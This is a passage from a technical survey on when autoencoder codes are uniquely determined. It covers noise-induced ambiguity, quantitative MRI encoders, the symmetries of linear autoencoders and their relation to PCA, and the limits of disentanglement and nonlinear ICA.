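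Noise can create ties even when the decoder is one-to-one. The decoder g(z) = (cos z, sin z) maps each direction z to its own point on a circle, but a noisy observation may fall inside the circle, where its best code is that of the nearest point on the circle. At the centre all codes are equally good, and two observations just to the left and right of the centre have best codes 180° apart. *Is an encoder within reach?* (Hauschultz, Palm and colleagues, 2022) estimates how far an observation can lie from the surface of possible reconstructions before it risks having more than one nearest point. For an autoencoder that compressed photographs of celebrities into 128 numbers, almost all the validation images lay beyond this safe distance, so they are not guaranteed to have a single best code, though they may have only one. In a test on handwritten digits, adding a penalty during training brought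 many more observations within the safe distance and raised the reconstruction error only slightly.

### Tissue properties from MRI scans

Doctors would like to use MRI to measure properties of tissue, such as how freely water moves in it, as well as to picture it. The scanner records several signals from each small volume, or voxel, under different settings, and a physical model relates these signals to the tissue's properties. In *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning*, Parker, Schroder and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained through such a model as an autoencoder in which the physical model is the decoder and the tissue properties are the latents.

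Sometimes the physical equations have two solutions for the same measurements, just as z and −z have the same square. *Mapping tissue microstructure of brain white matter in vivo* compares ways of estimating how fast water diffuses along nerve fibres, both inside and outside them. One method, WMTI, assumes that diffusion is no faster inside the fibres than outside, while its variant W-WMTI assumes that it is no slower, so the two methods can rank the speeds in opposite order on the same scan.

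In other models noise is the main source of ambiguity. A common test case is the intravoxel incoherent motion (IVIM) model, which separates water in tissue from blood in capillaries:

S(b) = S₀ · [f · e^(−b(D_fast + D_slow)) + (1 − f) · e^(−b · D_slow)]

Here b is the strength of the scanner's diffusion weighting, S₀ the overall brightness and f the share of the signal that comes from moving blood. D_slow describes diffusion in the tissue, and D_fast describes the additional motion of the blood. Exchanging the two exponentials gives the same signal but makes D_fast negative, so requiring D_fast to be positive leaves only one of the two solutions. Even so, many combinations of S₀, f, D_slow and D_fast fit a noisy signal almost equally well.

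Epstein, Bray and colleagues (2022), in *Choice of training label matters*, compared label-trained and reconstruction-trained encoders on this model. They simulated 100,000 signals at each of two signal-to-noise ratios (SNR), 15 and 30, and used the same small architecture throughout. To find good starting weights, they trained a label-based network 16 times, kept the run with the lowest validation loss, and started all the other networks from its weights. Differences between the networks therefore came from the training target and not from the seed. But because the reconstruction-trained encoder started from weights that already gave sensible tissue values, the experiment provides little evidence about how often such an encoder would end up on a wrong branch without that starting point.

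They then tested the networks on a grid of true tissue values, with 1,000 noisy signals at each point. The label-trained encoder had lower variance and a lower root mean squared error (RMSE), but more bias. Its estimates shrank towards the middle of the training range, which made different tissues look more alike. The reconstruction-trained encoder had little bias and higher variance, much like conventional curve fitting.

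A simpler model shows where this trade-off comes from. Let the true values z be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let x be z plus noise of standard deviation 1. The best label-trained encoder outputs x/2, the mean of z given x. An encoder trained through the decoder g(z) = z outputs x.

| | Label-trained encoder | Reconstruction-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output | x/2 | x |
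| Average estimate when z = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation for a fixed z | 0.5 | 1 |
| RMSE over all z | 0.71 | 1 |

Always guessing 0 gives an RMSE of 1 here, the same as the reconstruction-trained encoder, although such guesses contain no information about x. For this reason, Epstein and colleagues warn against judging encoders by RMSE alone.

They also trained an encoder a third way, replacing the true values with labels from conventional curve fitting, which gave a maximum likelihood estimate for each simulated signal. This encoder had low bias, like the reconstruction-trained one. So the bias of ordinary label training comes from using the true values as labels, since many true values are compatible with each noisy signal and the network learns their average. Giving both kinds of label equal weight produced intermediate bias and variance. On a real scan with an SNR of about 15, the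 same pattern appeared wherever the data covered the parameter range well, and the encoder trained on true values produced artificially smooth maps.

Low bias also depends on using the right loss. MRI scanners usually output the magnitude of a signal, which noise pushes upwards when the signal is weak. Where the true signal is zero, the average reading is about 1.25 times the noise's standard deviation. An encoder trained with squared error fits these inflated readings, so it underestimates how quickly the signal fades and therefore underestimates diffusion. In simulations at an SNR of 10, Parker and colleagues found that this bias reached about 30% for the tissue diffusion coefficient. A loss based on the correct noise distribution, the Rician, reduced the bias to at most about 3%, though the estimates varied more. At an SNR of 30, the bias from squared error still reached about 5%. On a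 scan of a volunteer's pelvis with an unusually high SNR of 395, the two losses gave nearly identical results.

Label training can also suffer from wrong assumptions about noise. In *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation*, Karat, Jallais and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in the scans they wanted to analyse and reproduced it in their simulated training data, including the upward shift of weak signals. This improved the precision of label-trained networks and reduced their bias to about that of curve fitting that accounts for the noise. The gain depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. The method addresses a different source of bias from the one in the IVIM comparison, where the estimates shrank towards the middle even though the training and test noise matched.

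The choice of training method often depends on the available data. *Quantitative mapping from conventional MRI using self-supervised physics-guided deep learning* (2026) trains through the physics of the scanner on a large and varied set of ordinary hospital scans, because few of these scans come with the quantitative maps needed for training on labels.

Better measurements can reduce the ambiguity. The review *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain* calls identifiability a central problem and recommends varying the diffusion times, directions and strengths within a scan. But more measurements can also add unknowns. *The sensitivity of diffusion MRI to microstructural properties and experimental factors* discusses a proposal to vary the echo time, another scanner setting, but doing so adds two parameters to the model.

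### Returning more than one code

An encoder can also output all the plausible codes. Bishop's mixture density network outputs a weight, a centre and a width for each of several bell curves, and training maximizes the probability of the labelled codes under the weighted sum of these curves. For the square, two curves are enough, with centres at 2 and −2 and a weight of one half each. If the network uses a single curve, as a standard variational autoencoder does for each observation, the best fit has a standard deviation of 2 and peaks at 0, which is the average of the two correct codes but not a correct code itself.

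The designer has to choose the number of curves, and the jumps can return. For the rod, the two centres are an ordered list representing an unordered pair of directions, which creates the responsibility problem. A third curve can help by replacing one of the others as that curve's weight falls to zero. The curve with zero weight can then move without affecting the answer.

Newer methods avoid fixing the number of peaks. Jallais and Palombo (2024), in *Introducing µGUIDE for quantitative imaging via generalized uncertainty-driven inference using deep learning*, simulate pairs of tissue properties and signals and train a normalizing flow on them. A flow is a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one, in this case the posterior distribution of the tissue properties given the signal. They called a result degenerate if the posterior of a property had two clearly separate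 peaks, and counted such cases in 10,000 simulations for three models of increasing complexity:

| Model | Degenerate cases for the worst-affected property, no noise | The same at an SNR of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball&Stick | 0 | 0 |
| Standard Model | 34 | 117 |
| Extended SANDI | 2,571 | 1,047 |

For the most complex model, an encoder with a single output would have missed a second answer in about a quarter of the noise-free cases. On real brain scans, this model's degenerate voxels lay mostly in white matter with complicated structure, such as crossing fibres.

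Computing each posterior takes about 0.02 seconds per voxel, compared with 29.3 seconds for Markov chain Monte Carlo, the classical sampling method. Training took another 11 minutes to about two hours, depending on the model and the hardware, and the flow must be retrained for each physical model. Jallais and Palombo estimate that processing 10,000 brain scans would take about six months. An alternative that needs less computation is to repeat an ordinary fit from several starting points, which can reveal a second solution but doesn't show how probable each one is.

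The simulations act as the prior, so if the training pairs for the square contain 2 nine times as often as −2, the posterior gives 2 a probability of 90% whenever the observation is 4. A robot can move its arm to only one setting at a time, so its controller still needs a rule for choosing among the codes, such as taking the one nearest the arm's current position.

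## The linear autoencoder, where every solution can be written down

Physics determined the decoder for the robot arm and the MRI scanner. Most autoencoders learn their decoders, and their solution sets are then usually too complicated to describe. The linear autoencoder is an exception because its encoder and decoder are matrices. The code is z = W₁x and the reconstruction is W₂z, so linear algebra is enough to list every solution.

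### Every minimum finds the same plane

Suppose each observation has three uncorrelated entries with mean zero and variances 9, 4 and 1. The covariance matrix Σ is then diag(9, 4, 1), and the PCA axes are the coordinate axes. The code has two entries, so W₁ has two rows and W₂ has two columns.

Every reconstruction is a weighted sum of the two columns of W₂, so all reconstructions lie in one plane. The best reconstruction of x within a given plane is the nearest point to x, which means that W₂W₁ should equal the matrix P that projects perpendicularly onto the plane. The loss is then the variance outside the plane,

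L = 14 − (9p₁ + 4p₂ + p₃),

where 14 is the total variance and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the diagonal entries of P. For any plane, these entries lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 2. The loss is therefore lowest when p₁ = p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0. The best plane contains the first two axes, the minimum loss is 1, and the FVE is 13/14, or 93%.

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the first two axes, so that P = UUᵀ. The columns of W₂ must span the same plane as the columns of U, so W₂ = UM⁻¹ for some invertible 2×2 matrix M. The condition W₂W₁ = UUᵀ then forces W₁ = MUᵀ. Conversely, every invertible M gives a solution, because M⁻¹M cancels in the product.

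*Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) proves that, in general, every global minimum spans the top principal subspace, and any solution (W₁, W₂) can be turned into another, (MW₁, W₂M⁻¹). It also proves that there are no other local minima. The gradient is zero at some worse solutions, such as the plane of the first and third axes (loss 4), but these are saddle points, where moving in some direction lowers the loss.

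The four solutions below all reconstruct the observation (3, 2, 1) as (3, 2, 0), and each has an average loss of 1.

| What M does to the code | Code | Sum of all squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 2) | 4 |
| Turns it clockwise by 45° | (3.54, −0.71) | 4 |
| Adds the second entry to the first | (5, 2) | 6 |
| Doubles the first entry and halves the second | (6, 1) | 8.5 |

The first entry of the code equals the first entry of x in the first solution, but accounts for only 69% of that entry's variance in the rotated solution. A linear predictor that uses the whole code does equally well with either solution. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for rotations in general.

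### The initial weights choose the solution

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If G stands for 2(I − W₂W₁)Σ, gradient flow changes the weights at the rates

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = GW₁ᵀ.

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both change at the rate W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂. Their difference,

D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ,

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training. This is the matrix version of the quantity a² − b² in the product model.

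At a solution, W₁W₁ᵀ is MMᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ is its inverse, so D = (MMᵀ)⁻¹ − MMᵀ. A run can end at the last solution in the table only if it started with D = diag(−3.75, 3.75). A run that starts with D = 0 must end where MMᵀ is the identity, which makes M a rotation or a reflection. Small initial weights give a D close to zero, so the resulting codes are close to a rotation or reflection of the principal components.

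D has three independent entries and M has four, so D leaves one angle in M undetermined. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) explains that rotational symmetries give no useful conserved quantity of this kind. The initial weights still determine the angle, but through the whole path of training. If a run starts from (RW₁, W₂Rᵀ) instead of (W₁, W₂), where R is a rotation, then R rotates every later point of the path, including the end. When the initial weights are independent draws from one normal distribution, all these rotated starts are equally likely, so no code entry is more likely to line up with a principal axis than with any mixture of principal axes. Baldi and Hornik expected M to look "random" in most runs, and thought this was the main reason earlier simulations had not revealed the connection to PCA.

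Finite steps change D, just as they change a² − b² in the product model. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) describes this change as a systematic drift towards flatter minima. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, in the closely related problem of matrix factorisation, D stays small if it starts small and the step size decreases fast enough.

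### An equal penalty leaves a rotation

Many training programs add an L2 penalty, also known as weight decay, which is λ times the sum of all squared weights. If M stretches the code by factors s₁ and s₂ along two perpendicular directions, the sum of squared weights at a solution is

s₁² + 1/s₁² + s₂² + 1/s₂².

This is at least 4, and it equals 4 only if both factors are 1. The penalty therefore favours the first two solutions in the table over the others but cannot distinguish between those two.

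*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds when the network minimises loss and penalty together. All the best solutions then differ only by a rotation or reflection of the code, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. With k code dimensions, the number of directions that leave the objective unchanged falls from k² to k(k − 1)/2, which is from 4 to 1 in the example and from 400 to 190 when k = 20. The penalty also makes D decay towards zero, here in proportion to exp(−4λt). *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves such exponential decay for a broader class of models.

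The penalty multiplies the reconstruction along a principal axis of variance v by 1 − λ/v. With λ = 0.36, the reconstruction shrinks by 4% along the first axis and 9% along the second, which raises the reconstruction loss from 1 to about 1.05. The network drops any axis with a variance below λ.

Kunin and colleagues began their work after Elad Plaut claimed that one could recover the principal axes from the decoder of an ordinary trained linear autoencoder. In Plaut's code they found an L2 penalty. The penalty shrinks each axis by a different amount, so a singular value decomposition of the decoder, which splits a matrix into rotations and stretches, can recover the axes. Plaut had mistaken the effect of this default setting for a property of the reconstruction objective, and he retracted the theorem after they wrote to him. Penalising the product W₂W₁ instead leaves M completely free. Adding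 noise to the inputs of a linear autoencoder amounts to penalising that product, so it leaves M free too.

Codes can be compared with each other even if they are determined only up to rotations and reflections. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks with wide hidden layers. Without a penalty, they could choose weights that arranged the hidden codes in the shape of an elephant and still gave the right outputs. With the smallest possible weights, the training data fully determined the similarities between codes. They also found that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the codes in this way, but robustness to noise in the inputs does not.

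### Picking out the axes

The objective has to treat the code entries differently to remove the rotation. One way is to penalise each entry's weights by a different amount. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, proved that the best solution then puts the principal axes in order of variance, with only their signs left free. Their result requires that the penalties increase from entry to entry, that the variances along the principal axes differ, and that the largest penalty is smaller than the smallest variance the code keeps.

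In the example, let the penalties be 0.1 for the first entry and 0.2 for the second. Encoding an axis of variance v in an entry with penalty λ adds 2λ − λ²/v to the objective. If the first entry encodes the axis with variance 9, the total is 1.5889, including 1 for the axis left out. If the entries swap axes, the total is 1.5931, so the correct order has the lower objective by only 0.0042.

Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) proposed a second method in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random number b and sets all code entries after the b-th to zero. With two entries, the objective is a weighted sum of the loss from the first entry alone and the loss from both. The loss from the first entry alone is at least 14 − 9 = 5, and equals 5 only if that entry reconstructs the first axis. The loss from both is at least 1. One solution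 can reach both minimums, so every best solution must, and the second entry then reconstructs the second axis. M can therefore only rescale each entry. If the decoder's columns must also be perpendicular and have length 1, only the signs remain free.

The objective must include every code length. Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026), in *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, point out that training only on the first 2, 4 and 8 entries, for example, still allows rotations within the blocks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–8.

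A uniquely determined axis can still be the wrong one for a task. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) gives an example with two groups whose means differ only in the first coordinate. That coordinate has a total variance of 2 and the second has a variance of 3, so a linear autoencoder with a single code entry keeps the second, which contains no information about the groups.

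### Equal variances leave a rotation

If the variances are instead 4, 4 and 1, the best plane is the same, but any two perpendicular directions in it can serve as principal axes. For any rotation Q within this plane, replacing (W₁, W₂) by (W₁Qᵀ, QW₂) gives a solution with the same loss, because the loss depends on the data only through the covariance, which Q leaves unchanged. This holds whether the decoder uses the whole code or only its first entry. Q also preserves the length of each row of W₁ and each column of W₂, so every L2 penalty stays the same, even if different latent dimensions are penalized unequally. Neither unequal penalties nor nested dropout can therefore remove this rotational ambiguity.

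In a finite sample, the two estimated variances will almost never be exactly equal, so training can select definite axes. But these axes reflect sampling noise and will differ in the next dataset. Variances that are close but not equal cause a milder version of this problem. When Talukder and colleagues trained on every code length, the learned directions matched the first principal axes almost perfectly, but were less accurate for later axes, whose variances were small and closely spaced.

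### Why the axes can take so long to appear

Gradient descent on the unequal penalties finds the right plane quickly, because a wrong plane raises the reconstruction error a lot. It then turns the code within that plane slowly, because the objective there is nearly flat. In the example above, even the worst arrangement, with the axes swapped, raises the objective by only 0.004, so someone watching the loss would probably stop training before the axes were in place.

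Bao and colleagues measured this difficulty by the condition number, the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum. Gradient descent needs more steps when this ratio is larger. For nested dropout with k code dimensions, the condition number is more than 8(k − 1)² even with the best choice of dropout probabilities, so it exceeds 2,888 for a code of 20 dimensions. Later code entries also learn from fewer training steps, and *σ-PCA* (2023) notes that their gradient updates are correspondingly smaller.

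In tests on synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, neither method came reasonably close to the axes within 50,000 passes through the data once the code was large. The Adam optimiser sped up training but did not solve this problem. Bao and colleagues then added to each update a small rotation calculated from the correlations between code entries. The rotation leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged, and it aligned the code much faster. So the slowness comes from the objectives, since a singular value decomposition can find the axes directly once training has found the plane.

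### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Many nonlinear autoencoders have a linear layer on each side of the code, so one can still insert M and M⁻¹ between these layers without changing the output. Gradient flow also still conserves D, since Du and colleagues require only that no nonlinearity lies between the two layers. An equal L2 penalty on both layers again restricts M to rotations and reflections. If the code passes through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, M can only reorder the entries and rescale them by positive factors. Gradient flow then conserves just one number per entry, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

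The link to the principal subspace depends on linearity. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, constructed data with two hidden factors that are dependent but uncorrelated. The covariance contains no information about the second factor, so a linear autoencoder cannot find its direction. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit partly recovered both directions, but its reconstruction loss was higher than the linear one's, so choosing the model with the lower loss would have given the less informative code.

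Ordering the entries also achieves less in a nonlinear network. A flexible decoder that is given the number of entries it will receive can undo a change from z₁ to z₁³, or from z₂ to z₂ + z₁², so neither change affects the losses in nested dropout. Such changes preserve the order of the entries but not the individual axes. *PCAE* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines unequal penalties on the variances of the code entries with a requirement that the encoder preserve distances along the surface on which the data lie. The distance requirement rules out these nonlinear changes and gives the variances a geometric meaning again.

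Ordering the latent dimensions can be useful even when the axes are not unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) extends nested dropout to sparse autoencoders. Variational autoencoders favour local principal axes because they add noise to the code.

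## Autoencoders meant to recover the hidden factors of images

Unequal penalties and nested dropout align a linear autoencoder's code with the directions in which the data vary most. Researchers who work with images usually want a separate coordinate for each property they would use to describe the scene. In Shapes3D, a standard set of test images, a program chooses the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's shape and size, and the viewing angle, then draws the image. A code is disentangled if changing one of these factors changes only one of its coordinates.

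Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. They also list the hoped-for benefits of disentangled representations, including easier interpretation, learning new tasks from fewer examples, and predicting what would happen if one factor changed. All of these require structural identifiability, because the coordinates have to match the factors that produced the images, and the network is trained only on the images.

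### Independence is enough for linear mixtures

Most methods assume that the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this assumption to recover factors that have been mixed linearly. It models the data as x = As, where s is a list of independent factors and A is an unknown invertible matrix. A typical use is to separate signals when each sensor has recorded a different mixture of them.

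Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points (s₁, s₂) fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° turns it into a diamond. The new coordinates are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because when the first is at its maximum, 1.41, the second must be 0. ICA can therefore rule out the rotated coordinates. In practice, it first whitens the data, transforming them linearly so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Only a rotation or reflection then remains unknown, and ICA searches for the one that makes the coordinates as independent as possible.

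If both factors are Gaussian, the cloud of points is round and looks the same after every rotation, so ICA fails. In *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain that this is partly because the covariances of n variables give only about n²/2 equations, too few to determine the n² entries of A. Non-Gaussian data give more information through their higher moments. If at most one factor is Gaussian, ICA recovers all the factors, but not their order, signs or scales.

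### Independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures

Images are nonlinear mixtures of their factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. They published a fuller account in 1999.

Ranks are enough to construct a false solution. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of two pixels, each of which depends on several factors. The first code coordinate is x₁ itself. The second is the percentage of images with the same x₁ that have a lower x₂. This percentage is spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. The two coordinates together determine both pixels, so reconstruction is perfect, but the first coordinate is the brightness of a pixel rather than a hidden factor. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary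 Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since any observed variable could pass for an independent component. Requiring non-Gaussian factors doesn't help, because each coordinate can be transformed separately to have almost any distribution.

Locatello and colleagues proved a related theorem for a learner that even knows the distribution of the true factors. Suppose that an object's horizontal position z₁ and its colour z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now define a mixed code by

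ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

| Image | True factors | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Object moved | (2, 1) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| Colour changed | (1, 2) | (2.12, 0.71) |

Changing one factor changes both coordinates of the mixed code. Yet ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are also independent standard normal variables, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities. Matching both the images and the distribution of the factors therefore does not determine which code is the true one.

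The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a density. Uniform factors, for example, can be mixed by converting each one to a standard normal variable at the same percentile, rotating the pair, and converting back. The factors (0.8, 0.5) become (0.84, 0), then (0.60, −0.60) after a 45° turn, and finally (0.72, 0.28). The factors (0.5, 0.5) don't move, so changing only the first factor from 0.5 to 0.8 changes both coordinates. Linear ICA would detect a plain rotation of the square, but here the last step makes the points fill the square evenly again, so the mixed coordinates have the same distribution as the original factors.

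Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement requires inductive biases that both select one solution and fit the way the data arose. They do not rule out achieving it in practice.

### The benchmark of 12,000 models

The same team then tested six disentanglement methods proposed by other researchers. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the code and penalises codes that stray from a chosen distribution. The noise favours some axes over others, so the methods had a better chance of success than the theorem alone suggests.

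The team trained more than 12,000 models, running each method with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on seven sets of simple images. Every model used the same architecture and optimiser and a code length of ten. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, models with poor settings often scored higher than models with good ones.

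Every disentanglement score requires the true factors, which a user of these methods would not have. Neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free quantities the researchers tried reliably indicated which runs were good. Settings that worked well on one dataset were of little help on another. Settings chosen by their score on the same dataset did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials with a new seed, compared with only 59.3% for settings chosen by the same score on a different dataset.

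Higher scores did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer labelled images either. This is weak evidence against disentanglement, since few of the models were well disentangled. The benchmark also covered only one family of models on toy-like images, and the 37% depends on the range of penalties that the team fixed in advance. It still showed that a single good run does not establish that a method works without the true factors if those factors were used to choose the run.

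### Three kinds of extra assumption

One remedy is to use data with an observed label u, such as a class or recording time. Suppose the factors are independent within each value of u, but their distributions change with u. In the example above, let position and colour both have variance 1 in daytime images, and let the variance of position rise to 4 at night. The mixed coordinates are still independent by day, but at night their covariance is (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so a learner can reject the mixed code. If both variances rose to 4, the mixed coordinates would be independent at night too, so the label helps only if it affects the factors differently.

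Khemakhem and co-authors built this idea into a variational autoencoder in 2020 by letting the distribution of the code depend on u. If u takes enough different values and changes the factors in sufficiently varied ways, the possible codes differ only in the order of their coordinates and in a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one. Nelson and colleagues point out that this result guarantees agreement between solutions. The guarantee extends to the true factors only if the data came from a model of the same form. *Indeterminacy and Strong Identifiability in Generative Models* (2022) describes a modified version that removes the remaining differences, so that each observation has a unique code. The approach requires someone to record a suitable u, although in a video, time can sometimes serve as u.

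Kivva and co-authors proved in 2022 that clusters can partly identify the factors even without labels. They assume that the code follows a mixture of Gaussians and that the decoder is one-to-one and piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Doubling z₁ wherever it is positive, for example, halves the density just above zero, so the density jumps at zero. A mixture of Gaussians has a smooth density, so the warped code breaks the assumption. Similar reasoning rules out every change except an invertible linear map and a shift. If the factors are also independent within each cluster, and their relative variances differ between clusters as they did between day and night, only the order, scale and starting point of each coordinate remain undetermined. If there is only one cluster, the code is a single Gaussian and the rotation is still possible.

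Another way to make the factors identifiable is to restrict the decoder more severely. The mixing of uniform factors stretched some parts of the square and squeezed others, so the true decoder and the false one cannot both preserve distances. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz and colleagues) proves identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles but may change sizes. If the decoder must also preserve distances, the factors are determined up to a rigid transformation, and linear ICA can then find the right rotation as long as the factors are not Gaussian.

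### When decoders only nearly preserve distances

Real decoders distort distances to some degree. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues, whose error bound appeared earlier, says how much this matters. Besides identical reconstructions from all best solutions and decoders that stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, it requires smooth, one-to-one decoders and codes that fill a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two codes stays inside it. Let Δ be the largest distance between two codes. The proof then compares two solutions, with encoders f₁ and f₂ and decoders g₁ and g₂:

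1. Both solutions reconstruct each observation identically. Decoding a code with g₁ and then applying the inverse of g₂ therefore turns f₁(x) into f₂(x). Call this translation between the codes T.
2. Each of the two steps in T changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T changes them by at most (1 + L)². Because the regions are convex, the same limit applies to large distances.
3. No distance is longer than Δ, so T changes none of them by more than (2L + L²)Δ.
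4. A theorem from geometry states that a map which nearly preserves all distances lies close to one that preserves them exactly. The gap is at most c·√(2L + L²)·Δ, where c depends only on the number of code dimensions.
5. A map that preserves all distances exactly is a rigid transformation, so f₁ and f₂ agree up to such a transformation and this error.

The constant c is large, about 18.8 for a code with three dimensions. With L = 0.01, the bound is 2.7Δ, which guarantees nothing, since one can always shift two codes of this size to within about 2Δ of each other. For the bound to be a tenth of Δ, L would have to be about 0.000014. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect better agreement as L shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee close agreement for ordinary networks.

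A second theorem covers whitening the codes and then applying linear ICA. This replaces the unknown rotation with a signed permutation, and the error ε becomes at most Kε + K′ε². Both constants grow when ICA's measure of fit has no sharp peak at the best rotation. With Gaussian codes, the measure is flat and the guarantee disappears. This theorem also concerns only agreement between runs.

To prove that the autoencoder recovers the true factors, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, and that the process that turns factors into images itself nearly preserves distances. Their proof treats this process as another decoder and compares the trained decoder with it.

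They illustrate the last condition with a white square on a black background. Moving the square slightly to the right whitens a strip of pixels on one side and blackens a strip on the other. The strips have the same area wherever the square is, so equal movements change the image by equal amounts. If the square's size can also vary, the same movement changes more pixels when the square is larger. They estimate that a fourfold range of sizes distorts distances by a factor of up to 2. This corresponds to L = 1, so even this toy example is far outside the range in which the bound is informative.

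### Tests on digits, rendered scenes and cells

Experiments are needed to tell whether the approach works better than the bound guarantees. Nelson and colleagues first trained pairs of autoencoders with two-number codes on handwritten digits, varying how close the networks were to linear. When the decoders distorted distances less, the paired autoencoders agreed more closely after a rigid alignment, but they reconstructed the digits less accurately.

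They also compared existing masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. For one pair, the best reordering and sign changes left an average disagreement of 0.197, measured as a share of the largest distance between codes. ICA reduced it to 0.145 without using information about which codes belonged to the same image. The best rigid alignment, which does use that information, reduced it to 0.109, so ICA achieved 59% of that improvement. The best linear map reduced it to 0.036, so the two codes also differed by unequal stretches, which would not happen if the decoders preserved distances closely.

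For disentanglement, they trained ordinary autoencoders, varied only the weight decay, and applied linear ICA to the codes. The table gives modularity scores, which are highest when each coordinate encodes only one factor. The β-VAE is a method from the 2018 benchmark. QLAE restricts each code coordinate to a small set of values.

| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
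| Shapes3D, simple objects | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, a rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, a rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

ICA raised the score considerably on all three sets of rendered images, so a large part of the entanglement in these autoencoders was linear. It made almost no difference on the photographs. Nelson and colleagues describe the results as state of the art, which fits the comparison with other continuous codes but not the one with QLAE. The two autoencoder columns average three runs each, with a standard error as large as 0.17 for Isaac3D, while the β-VAE and QLAE columns are five-run averages from an earlier study by other researchers. Nelson and colleagues also used the true factors to choose the weight decay and the stopping point, so the scores show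 the method at its best and leave open how to choose a good run without labels.

The cell experiment had no known factors. Biologists switch off a gene in some cells, then stain and photograph the cells, hoping to see what the gene does. The images also reflect which plate the cells grew on and which microscope took the picture, and a classifier may learn these differences instead of the gene's effect. Nelson and colleagues trained decision trees on the codes of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for such images, to distinguish altered cells from untreated ones. They tested the trees on plates left out of the training data. The table gives the probability that the classifier ranks an image of altered cells above one of untreated cells, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

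| Gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened, random rotation | Whitened, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

ICA gave the best result for all six genes tested, with gains over whitening of 0.004 to 0.025. The random rotation is a useful control because it keeps all the information in the whitened code, so ICA's advantage over it must come from the choice of axes. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, so it generalises better when the relevant biology is concentrated in a few coordinates. These modest gains show that the axes are useful, but not that they are the true biological factors.

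### Can anyone check the assumptions?

One objection is that all these guarantees rest on conditions nobody can verify with real data. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* makes this criticism of labels, mixtures and similar restrictions, and Nelson and colleagues say their main limitation is that their distance condition is hard to test.

The sceptic is right about the true factors. Locatello and colleagues' construction can turn a model whose decoder preserves distances into one whose decoder does not, and both produce exactly the same images, so no number of images can reveal which model describes the world. Checking a code against a label reveals some errors, such as the correlation at night, but a code that passes could still be wrong.

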